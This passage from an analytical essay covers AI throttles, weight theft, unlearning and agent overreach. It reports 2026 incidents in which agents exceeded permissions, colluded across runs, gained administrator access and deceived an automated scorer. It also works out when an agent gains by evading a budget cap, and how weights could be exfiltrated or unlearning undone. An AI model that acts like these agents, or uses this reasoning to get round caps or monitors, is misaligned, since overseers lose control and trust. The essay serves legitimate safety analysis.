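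The change drew two kinds of criticism, one of which concerned trust. In a reply to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky concedes that this impression was easy to get and that Anthropic was responsible for it. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments.

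Williams and Freund make the other criticism in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. They argue that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that a published report admitting to high risk would alarm people less than a pause would. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Even so, they came to view the revision more favourably. The old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones, so the promise had always been conditional, and they would rather have an honest policy than a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic also kept the protections already in place.

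Their argument about honesty is persuasive, but in making it they concede the critics' main point, that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Later in the year, Anthropic delayed its next model although no incident had forced it to, so a company can limit itself without a binding rule. But nothing about the delay prevents Anthropic from ending it, so the critics' point still holds.

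In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei had not explained how the company would find this out. He added that the major developers' more recent promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees had already proved hard to keep in full, because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

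### Full strength or as deployed?

Developers' safety frameworks generally cover both what a model can do and how the developer will restrict it, but at different steps. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. For its assessment of Astra, OpenAI published results obtained with access meant for cybersecurity defenders, which allows more than the ordinary service. It concluded that Astra had reached the highest level, Critical, but then approved the release because it judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. In its risk reports, Anthropic also considers a model's capabilities together with the current measures against misuse and reaches one overall judgement.

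Judging the model with its safeguards on makes sense because that is how the public uses it, but the final judgement then holds only while the safeguards stay on. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model, and that Fable 5 offered no such unique offensive capability. Both statements were about the same underlying model, and the one about Fable 5 would become false if the safeguards failed or Anthropic removed them.

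Throttles make the problem worse because they are easy to change. An evaluator might test a model under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and the operator might later raise the cap to 50 million. In the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, the same increase lengthened the best models' time horizon about sevenfold. Since the weights stay the same, the operator may not think of the result as a new model that needs a new assessment. An engineer can change a token cap in minutes, while Anthropic plans a risk report every three to six months. Amodei's proposed legislation would require an assessment before training or internal deployment of new frontier models, but it is unclear whether an old model with a higher cap would count as new.

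Evaluators could address this by also testing for latent capability and listing every limit their conclusion depends on. The operator would have to repeat the assessment before loosening any of those limits. This would delay restoration, but only for as long as the tests take.

### The case for limits that can be undone

The ease of lifting a throttle is also an argument for using one. Evidence about a new model is usually poor at first. A developer that can reverse a limit loses less if the limit proves unnecessary, so it can act on evidence too weak to persuade most companies to scrap a product. OpenAI added monitoring requirements for Astra on 7 August, when it thought that the model might have critical cyber capabilities, and did not confirm this until 1 September. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections against chemical and biological misuse because it could no longer show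 that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

A hypothetical example shows how much less a delay can cost than permanent withdrawal. Suppose a model would earn $10 billion, spread evenly over a year, and there is a 10 per cent chance that releasing it would cause $50 billion of harm. Permanently withdrawing it would cost $10 billion to prevent $5 billion of expected harm. A six-week delay would cost about $1.2 billion in lost earnings. If tests during the delay reliably reveal whether the model is dangerous, the developer gives up the remaining $8.8 billion only if it is. The total expected cost is then about $2 billion, and the delay still prevents $5 billion of expected harm. Even if the tests detected only half of dangerous models, the expected cost would be about $1.6 billion and the delay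 would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm.

OpenAI makes a related argument from experience. It found problems with its long-running model that its tests had missed because it had given a few staff access that it could withdraw. An organisation that could only release a model fully or not at all would have found them later or never. Reversibility also limits the damage from mistakes. If Anthropic was right that the government's order against Fable 5 was a misunderstanding, the company and its customers lost the model for 18 days rather than permanently.

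This argument depends on the developer using the time to learn something. In the example, a delay without tests would cost $1.2 billion and only postpone the harm. Karnofsky expects developers to spend a long time unable to show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. During such a period, the cost of a limit keeps growing while the case for it stays the same, so it matters a great deal whether the limit stays or lapses if nobody reaches a decision. OpenAI's research workloads stayed off until each one met the new security standard, so the limit remained in place by default. Anthropic's delay lasts until January unless the company decides to extend it.

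## What would someone who stole the weights get?

A thief who copies the weights does not need the operator to lift the throttle, because the limits stay on the operator's servers. The Greek news site Newsit points out that whoever holds a stolen model can run it without the safety limits the company applies to its public service.

Theft also removes the difference between a restricted service and an unrestricted one. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, notes that the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 have identical weights. A thief who copied the public service's weights would therefore have the restricted model too.

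### What a thief still needs

A weights file does nothing until somebody runs it, and that takes chips, serving software and a scaffold.

Chips are the main expense. A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so it has to be split across several. Software to run the model is easier to find, since free programs such as vLLM already run open-weight models. If a closed model has an unusual internal design, though, the thief would need either the developer's own code or engineers who could work out how the parts fit together.

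A thief who took the weights but not the developer's scaffold might start with a weaker agent and then improve its scaffold. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a poor scaffold can leave much of a model's capability unused.

Someone who stole the weights would be limited by their own resources rather than by the operator's throttle. How much this limits them depends on how much computing the model needs for each task and how many tasks they want done.

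### Ord's argument

Toby Ord made this argument in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* in October 2025. He considered what would happen if developers stopped training much larger models and improved performance by using more inference on each task. In his scenario, training computation levels off at about the scale of GPT-5, while inference per task grows a hundredfold.

Stolen weights would then be less attractive to anyone who wanted to run the model at scale. The thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference. If training costs F, each task costs v and the thief wants N tasks done, theft avoids this share of the total cost:

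F / (F + vN)

Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and a thief wants it to do a billion tasks. If each task costs $1 to run, stealing the weights saves half of the total cost. If each task costs $100, it saves about 1 per cent. The saving is still $1 billion, but an organisation with $100 billion to spend on inference could probably have trained its own model.

For someone who wants only ten tasks done, however, the tasks cost $1,000 at $100 each, and theft avoids nearly the whole cost of having such a model.

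Ord adds that heavy inference could increase this kind of misuse, because more models could reach the performance a dangerous task requires. A thief who could not get the best model might steal an older or less well-guarded one and run it with more inference compute. Developers would then have to protect more models, even though each was worth less to a commercial rival.

Ord's example, a thief who wants the information needed to acquire chemical or biological weapons, may not be the best case for his argument. He writes that extra inference helps most on tasks with many steps and on tasks with objectively checkable answers, such as some mathematics and programming. The AI Security Institute's results fit this pattern: larger inference budgets greatly improved cyberattacks but barely improved medical advice. A thief with an older model and plenty of chips would probably gain more at finding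 software flaws than at recalling facts the model never learned. Ord also notes that performance often plateaus however much computing is added, so a larger budget will not always bring an older model up to the level of a newer one.

The argument changes if developers spend the extra inference during training instead. Ord illustrates this with AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind that plays the board game Go. It consisted of a neural network and a search procedure that called the network thousands of times before each move. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search would choose, ran the search with the improved network, and repeated the process.

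The finished program had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. A thief with enough computing power to run the search would have had a player far stronger than any human. Even with very little computing power, the thief would have had a professional-level player, because training had moved much of the benefit of search into the weights.

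If developers could do the same with language models, the weights would again be worth stealing for large-scale use. Ord was unsure whether this would work and had not seen a developer do it.

### One long task or a million

Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, gives an idea of how much data a thief would have to copy. Its size is public because Mistral published the weights on 29 October 2026. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the model has about a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). At one byte each, they take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

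The model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. It contains 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and each step of the calculation uses four of them plus one that is always active. The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* quotes Mistral's launch statement as giving 49 billion active parameters, while news.at gives 52 billion, based on the model's documentation.

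Each active parameter takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. For a task of 100 million tokens, the largest budget in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, the lower figure gives:

2 × 49 billion × 100 million ≈ 10^19 operations

A chip that sustains 3 × 10^14 operations a second would need about nine hours. With 52 billion active parameters it would need about half an hour more.

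This is a lower bound, because chips that generate text usually spend more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) explains that a model can process a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to generate its answer one token at a time, so it typically processes input three to ten times as fast as it generates output.

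The terabyte of weights also has to fit in memory. All the examples in the model's documentation use eight graphics processors. If each processor can read 4 terabytes a second from its memory, the eight together can write at most about 650 tokens a second, because every new token requires reading 49 gigabytes of active parameters. At that speed, 100 million tokens take about 43 hours. Delays between the chips would add time, but an agent reads many of its tokens instead of writing them, which would save time. The job would probably take between several hours and several days.

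Prices give a second estimate. Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens that the model reads and $2.10 per million that it writes, so 100 million would cost between $70 and $210, or less if the agent often reread the same material. A thief with a single task would pay more per token, because Mistral can serve many customers at once on the same chips. Renting eight chips for 43 hours at $3 an hour each would cost the thief about $1,000.

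The table compares one such task with a million in a day, which is closer to what a large company or government would want from a stolen model.

| | One task | A million tasks in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10^19 | 10^25 |
| Chips needed, at 3 × 10^14 operations a second | One, for nine hours | About 380,000, all day |
| Cost at Mistral's prices | $70 to $210 | $70 million to $210 million |

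Mistral trained the model on 3,800 chips, so a million tasks a day would take about a hundred times as many of the chips in this example. Mistral's chips are recent and may be several times as fast, but a thief using them would still need many times more than Mistral used for training.

A shortage of chips therefore limits how much work a thief can do with a stolen model, but hardly limits how difficult a single job can be. Ord makes a similar calculation for developers, in which a model that needs a hundred times as much inference can run only 1 per cent as many copies on the same chips. This would slow the spread of a stolen model through an economy, but would not stop the thief from using it for one cyberattack.

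Governments could try to keep thieves from getting chips, but inference, unlike training, does not need one large data centre. Ord expects more companies will be able to supply it, which would weaken export controls, data-centre monitoring and rules that make suppliers check their customers' identities.

### How well do developers guard their weights?

The scale that security specialists use most for this comes from RAND (2024), a study by an American research organisation of how attackers might steal model weights. The study identified 38 routes, from tricking an employee to a military takeover, and estimated how likely different attackers were to succeed with each. It estimated that an amateur had less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable states had a chance of over 80 per cent.

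RAND proposed five security levels, each aimed at a stronger class of attacker. The table follows the summary by Rinberg and colleagues.

| Level | Attackers that it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading hacking institutions |
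| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

Some of the measures for the highest security level were not yet feasible in 2024. But RAND thought developers could carry out its more urgent recommendations within a year, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access.

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just below it. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial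 Times that neither company was fully at level 3 and that a highly capable state such as China could overcome their defences.

The main finding does not depend on anonymous sources, because Anthropic had published much the same thing in August. According to ai.rud.is, the company designed its protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, and explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and state hackers who use new chains of software flaws. It added that no other leading developer could stop those attackers either. RAND's level 3 covers insiders, so their exclusion may be one reason for the "just below".

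Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that Newsit reports. Anthropic accepted that it had to invest more in defending against advanced state attackers, and said protecting the strongest models was a matter of national security that required cooperation with government. OpenAI said that security was among its main priorities and that it had several layers of protection, some of which used AI.

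Better security could also slow the development of new models. The measures Rosen listed were isolation from outside networks, tighter control of suppliers and less access for employees. Developers therefore have some of the same reasons to delay stronger security as to lift a throttle early. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories should "frankly be required to do a lot more".

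newmoney's *Financial Times* makes clear that a low security rating is not evidence of a theft. There is little public evidence of actual thefts. In April 2025, TIME's *Exclusive Report* described a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, whose authors said they had learned of one attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. The article does not specify whether that included weights. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because thieves can copy the weights and leave the original file in place, and neither the thief nor the company has much reason to disclose the theft.

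### Limits on outgoing data

An operator cannot disconnect the servers that run a public model, because the servers have to send answers to customers. But answers are much smaller than the weights, so the operator can limit how much data they send out.

Suppose a service sends its customers 30 gigabytes of text a day, and the operator caps the servers' outgoing data at that amount. Sending out a one-terabyte file would take at least 33 days, even if customers received nothing in the meantime. Anthropic includes limits of this kind in its list of protections, according to ai.rud.is.

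The delay gives the operator time to notice. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that an operator has the same chance p of detecting the theft each day, so that the chance of a thief escaping notice for T days is:

(1 − p)^T

If p, the daily chance of detection, is 2 per cent, a theft that takes one day has a 98 per cent chance of going unnoticed. That chance falls to 51 per cent for a theft that takes 33 days and to 2 per cent for one that takes 200 days. Brown and colleagues warn that compressing the weights could cut the time needed from months to days, so an operator who bases the limit on the full file size may have much less time to detect a theft than expected.

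An intruder who controls a server could also hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers. To detect this, Rinberg and colleagues propose having a separate, better-protected server repeat the model's calculation with the same random seed and estimate how likely the model was to choose each token in the answer. Small differences between chips prevent an exact match, but hidden data causes larger deviations.

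They tested the check on open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing information could still hide stolen data. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a busy service would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The models they tested were far smaller than Mistral Large 4, but the principle does not obviously depend on the model's size. One of the five authors works at Anthropic, which would benefit from such a defence.

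Rinberg and colleagues point out that a slow theft may also be worth less, because the model may no longer be valuable by the time the thief has the last piece. That is true for a commercial rival, but less so for Ord's thief, who needs the model for a few hard tasks. A model that can plan a dangerous experiment today will still be able to do so in 200 days. Cyberattacks are in between, because defenders may by then have used newer models to fix the flaws the old one could find.

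A software limit on data transfer is an active safeguard, while a connection that physically cannot carry more data is closer to a passive one. Neither would stop an employee from walking out with the weights on a portable drive, or protect backup copies or the machines engineers use to develop the model.

### Copying behaviour instead of weights

A rival can use distillation to copy some of a model's capability without stealing its weights. The rival sends the model many requests through one or more accounts, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them.

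Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026), a Hungarian news article that cites Reuters, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, or about 1.6 million a day, to people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* quotes Anthropic describing one such operation as an "industrial-scale, covert campaign". The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic also accused the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models. These are a competitor's accusations, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much the other models improved.

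Brown and colleagues cite earlier research in which distilled models typically performed significantly worse than the models they were trained to imitate. A model run from stolen weights would perform as well as the original, because the weights are an exact copy.

A throttle also gives some protection against distillation that it cannot give against theft. A rival distilling the model can collect only what the service produces. If the service stops every task at 20,000 tokens, it never completes a two-day programming job, so the rival has no record of one to train on. The protection is incomplete, because the rival can train a new model on useful habits from thousands of short tasks and then run it with a much larger token budget. The protection also disappears if the developer sells a high-budget version to anyone.

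### After an open release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download what a thief would otherwise have had to steal. Mistral offered Large 4 through its own servers from 6 October and published the weights three weeks later. It can still cap tokens, slow the service or close accounts on those servers, but a user who dislikes the limits can now download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

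According to news.at, the licence lets users train the model further and use it commercially, but they need a separate licence to offer it to others as a service. That condition may deter a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it will not deter a criminal. The licence also sets no limit on tokens or tools.

Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier. It reports that the model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate it has measured among open models. But people who download the model can train it further, which can change how it responds.

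Ord's argument also applies to open models. The more inference a model needs, the less useful its weights are to an ordinary user, but someone with one difficult and harmful task can still pay for that inference. A developer who detects a theft early may stop it before the whole file has been copied. After an open release, the developer cannot recall the copies, so it has to remove any capability it wants to withhold from the weights before publishing them.

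## Could the system lift its own limits?

An operator can lift a throttle by changing a setting, and a thief who steals the model can run it without the throttle, which stays on the operator's servers. A model acting as an agent could also lift the throttle itself if it found a way to use more computing power or take more actions than its operator allows. Researchers debated whether an agent would try this long before anyone had built one that could.

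### Why more resources help with almost any goal

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies, which it calls drives, "unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to improve themselves and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. A system with a harmless goal could therefore still cause harm.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the idea more generally as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because the same means are useful for most ends. If he is right, an operator cannot assume that an agent that only wants to tidy spreadsheets has no use for more computing power.

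The reasoning is simple for a token budget. Let V(B) be the value, by the agent's own goal, of the best plan that costs at most B tokens. The agent could also afford that plan with a larger budget B′, so:

V(B′) ≥ V(B) whenever B′ > B

This holds for any goal, as long as unused tokens have no downside for the agent. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the exception of a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

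The inequality does not show that an agent will try to get a bigger budget, since trying may not be worth the effort or risk. In the draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to study an agent with randomly selected desires. He concluded that we should not think it more likely than not that the agent will make choices that promote its own survival or gain it resources. This gives some reason to doubt that almost any goal leads to resource-seeking. However, resources are valuable mainly for what they make possible later, so the result depends on whether the mathematical model includes those later choices. Operators also give agents long and difficult tasks rather than random goals, and more tokens are plainly useful for such tasks.

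### An agent that settles for "good enough"

An operator might hope to avoid the problem by giving an agent a modest target. Such an agent, called a satisficer, is content once its expected result is good enough, while a maximiser always chooses the option with the highest expected value. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of a satisficer that values paperclips and has a target of 9. It is content once it is 90 per cent sure that it has built ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9, and it does not build more or keep recounting them to make sure.

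Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to modify itself may still turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser takes the best option every time, and a satisficer sometimes takes a worse one. So for any measure of value U:

Expected U with a maximiser of U ≥ expected U with a satisficer of U

A satisficer with a plan that would reach its target could also become a maximiser and let the maximiser carry out the plan, which should work at least as well. Nothing in the satisficer's goal rules this out, and the resulting agent would no longer have a stopping point.

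The word "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong, because a satisficer has no preference among the plans that reach its target. If its current budget is enough, it may simply reach the target within that budget. The argument is stronger when the budget is too small, because the satisficer would then miss its target by staying within it.

Designers have tried to rule out excess directly. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes algorithms that aim to make the expected value of a variable equal a given target, so overshooting is a failure too. But such an agent still needs enough resources to hit the target.

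### When does exceeding a budget pay?

An agent that cares only about its present task may still gain by breaking a limit on that task. A common and good objection to the idea that every capable agent will seek unlimited power is that a language model need not pursue any goal beyond its task, so it has no reason to go on collecting resources once it has, say, tidied a spreadsheet. But this objection does not cover limits that hinder the task itself.

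Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p(B) on a budget of B tokens, and success is worth V. By exceeding its limit, it could use a larger budget B′. The operator detects this with probability d and imposes a penalty F. Exceeding the limit then pays if:

[p(B′) − p(B)] × V > d × F

The table gives hypothetical figures for an agent that could reach 5 million tokens by exceeding its cap. Success is worth 100 points. The operator detects 10 per cent of violations and deducts 200 points for each one detected, so the expected penalty is 20 points per violation.

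| Task and cap | Success under the cap | Success with 5 million tokens | Gain in points | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, 20,000 tokens | 90% | 98% | 8 | No |
| Hard task, 3 million tokens | 50% | 60% | 10 | No |
| Hard task, 1 million tokens | 30% | 60% | 30 | Yes |
| Hard task, 20,000 tokens | 2% | 60% | 58 | Yes |

On the hard task, tightening the cap from 3 million to 20,000 tokens raises the gain from 10 to 58 points. A tight throttle on a hard task therefore strengthens the incentive it is supposed to contain. On the easy task, the same cap creates little incentive because the agent can nearly always succeed within it.

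Developers can penalise the agent during training for exceeding its limit. The same inequality applies, even if the model never calculates it, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward on average. With a penalty of 100 points, equal to the value of success, developers would have to detect more than 58 per cent of violations on the hard task with the tightest cap. Below that rate, training would encourage the agent to exceed its limit.

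A tight cap also has an advantage that the table leaves out, which is that an agent needs tokens to get round a limit. If an attempt works with probability a, the condition becomes:

a × [p(B′) − p(B)] × V > d × F

Suppose an attempt to get around the cap succeeds 10 per cent of the time with 20,000 tokens and 80 per cent with 1 million. The expected gain on the hard task is then 5.8 points under the tight cap and 24 points under the looser one, so only the agent with 1 million tokens has a reason to try. With these figures, the most dangerous cap is one that leaves an agent too few tokens to finish its task but enough to look for a way around the limit. A tight cap loses its advantage if agents can share what they find.

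### Two incidents in 2026

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Limits on each agent therefore did not limit what the group could do. In September, an agent in training that should have had no access to the live internet reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. A cap on an agent's own tokens may therefore not cover work that another model does for it.

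The July incident supports the part of the example about hard tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the agents' cybersecurity test. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Such a task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

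Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents had impossible tasks. No budget would have let them solve these honestly, so the agents looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. In the formula, p(B) must therefore mean the chance that the agent gets credit for success, whether or not it has done the work.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. Many already had an answer it would have accepted, but they carried on for days because they believed it would check how they had obtained the answer. According to OpenAI, none of this improved their scores. An operator who works out an agent's incentives from the real scoring rules may therefore get them wrong, because the agent acts on what it believes the rules are.

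The idea that tight budgets encourage overreach has less support. OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible had used extremely large amounts of reasoning effort, so they were hardly short of tokens. Wijk and colleagues, however, report that some agents acted as recruiters, finding others with little budget left and persuading them to risk failing their own tasks to benefit the group. This is consistent with agents having little to lose when they have few tokens left, but it is weak evidence because the recruiters chose whom to approach.

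Individual budgets also mattered less once agents could hand work to one another. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation describes an agent that passed its work to another agent with the same task "but a larger budget". The second agent then organised much of the group's effort to deceive the scorer. An operator would have to limit the group's total budget, as with slowed copies that share a job.

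### Goals and penalties

Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's early explanation that the agents acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" and not out of malice. This fits the objection that models pursue only their tasks, and it shows how much damage an agent can do with no goal beyond its task.

However, some agents did go beyond their tasks. OpenAI reports that they stopped considering what would help with their own assignments and began to seek access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. This resembles the drive to acquire resources that Omohundro described. But it may not reflect a lasting goal of the model's own, since OpenAI says one cause of the incident was the agents' habit of adopting each other's goals.

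Greenblatt attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an internal research model, which OpenAI says is of comparable scale. The comparison is rough because the shares also depend on how many agents of each model were running. Still, it suggests that overreach depends on a model's training as well as its size.

The evidence on training penalties is mixed. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal model, and that it had unknowingly reinforced the cheating. In the September incident, by contrast, IANS reports that the reward signal correctly penalised the behaviour, but the agent still did it.

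Training can penalise the agent for breaking a limit only after it has done so, and a single violation may be enough to cause harm outside the company. One violation does not prove that penalties are useless, because a penalty makes a behaviour rarer over many attempts and this agent was still in training. Rather than rely on the penalty, OpenAI stopped the run and decided not to resume training that model.

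Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues worked independently and without payment, but they had only six days in total at the company. OpenAI also set the period they examined and could redact non-public information. The agents in July had reduced safeguards, so the incident is a poor guide to how often agents in a public service would do the same.

### What have agents actually achieved?

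The incidents bear on three separate claims about agents and their limits, and the evidence for each is very different.

**There is strong evidence that agents have exceeded their permissions.** Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the shared message board while the attack was growing. Over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was outside the scope of their work. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes a milder case, in which agents went beyond their instructions by finding freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and posting it elsewhere on the internet. The regulator said the agents had not obtained any nonpublic information.

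**Agents have gained resources.** OpenAI says that agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. They also pooled work and computing power from separate test runs. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability, even a very long-lived one, would probably not have reached. Agents could therefore get the benefit of a larger budget without anyone changing the cap on any individual agent.

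None of these incidents provides evidence that an agent has restored its own full capability in a lasting way. An agent would have to free itself from its limits and stay free after the operator tried to put them back. In July the agents' runs still ended, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity on the message board then fell sharply. OpenAI later stopped the remaining test runs and quarantined the internal model's weights.

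The agents came closest to a lasting gain in early July. OpenAI's repairs to an internal system happened to erase an earlier message board, and agents set up another within days. The group regained this resource only because OpenAI had started new agents in the meantime. An operator that can still stop every run and control every copy of the weights can end a gain of this kind if it notices. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that uncovered the July activity on the 19th, eleven days after the second board appeared.

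### Tests of self-replication

A model that lifted its own limits could keep them off by copying its weights to computers that the operator does not control, where the copy would run without the operator's throttles. The UK AI Security Institute tests some of the necessary skills with its RepliBench benchmark. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who developed it, divide self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying the weights out, getting the copy to run on new computers, and keeping it running there for a long time.

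The UK AI Security Institute published results for seven models. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on nine groups in their hardest versions. Allowing ten attempts is generous, because a model with only a 6.7 per cent chance of success on each attempt has an even chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Outside a test, the failed attempts might alert somebody.

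According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 RepliBench tasks, while two models exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025. They were best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power. They struggled with the steps that would make restoration last, such as installing a copy on new machines and keeping access to them.

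The institute considered these models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. A model with a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time (0.6^4), even if nobody was watching. The institute also had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect RepliBench score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try.

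These findings cover models released up to October 2025, so they may understate what newer models can do. Modest progress on each step would also greatly raise the chance of completing all four. If each step succeeded 90 per cent of the time, that chance would be 66 per cent.

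## Can the capability be taken out of the weights instead?

The operator, the thief and the agent can all restore a throttled model because its weights still hold the full capability. If a developer removed a dangerous skill from the weights, lifting a limit would not bring it back. Somebody would have to train the skill back in, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of data. How well removal protects people therefore depends on how much training that takes.

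### Hidden skills

A failed test cannot show whether a skill is absent or latent. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models with skills they knew were latent. They trained a capable model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, for example, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote code as badly as one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the skill without using the password.

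On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example cannot teach a model to program, so the skill must already have been in the weights. Multiple-choice tasks needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Fine-tuning on one locked skill could also unlock others, even those with a different password. Fine-tuning worked less well when the examples were poor, which could be a problem for a skill that no human can demonstrate.

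Researchers have since used fine-tuning in the same way to check whether methods that claim to remove a skill really do.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means training a finished model to lose a skill but keep its other skills. One leading method, RMU, uses a set of texts to forget and a set to retain. The training pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern on the texts to forget and keeps it as it was on the texts to retain.

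A capability that seems to have been removed from the weights can return after brief fine-tuning. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 8 billion parameters on weapons-related biology questions, each with four possible answers. The original model scored 48 per cent. After RMU, an unlearning method, it scored 26 per cent, about the same as guessing. After about 23 steps of fine-tuning, each a small update to the weights, it scored 65 per cent.

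The fine-tuning need not concern the forgotten subject. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities of a model that had gone through RMU. According to *KUDA* (2026), storing an unlearned model's weights at lower precision can also restore the information. An operator could therefore bring a capability back by accident while adapting a model for a customer or making it cheaper to run.

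*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test that rules out the possibility that the fine-tuning is teaching the model the facts afresh. Researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them and question it about the rest. If the two groups of facts are unrelated, any the model recalls from the second group must have stayed in the weights. In 2024, Deeb and Roger recovered more than 88 per cent of the supposedly lost performance this way.

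An unlearned skill is therefore only slightly harder to recover than a throttled one. A few minutes of training will often restore it, even if a bigger token budget does not.

### Leaving the material out

Data filtering removes dangerous material before training, so the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered text. Their filter searched for listed terms such as "pathogen". The strict version dropped every document that contained at least two of them, about 8 per cent of the main training set. In a later stage of training, a milder version passed such documents to a small classifier, which decided which to drop. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

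The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but they contained much less knowledge about biological threats. The researchers then attacked them by fine-tuning on 24,453 scientific documents about such threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training did.

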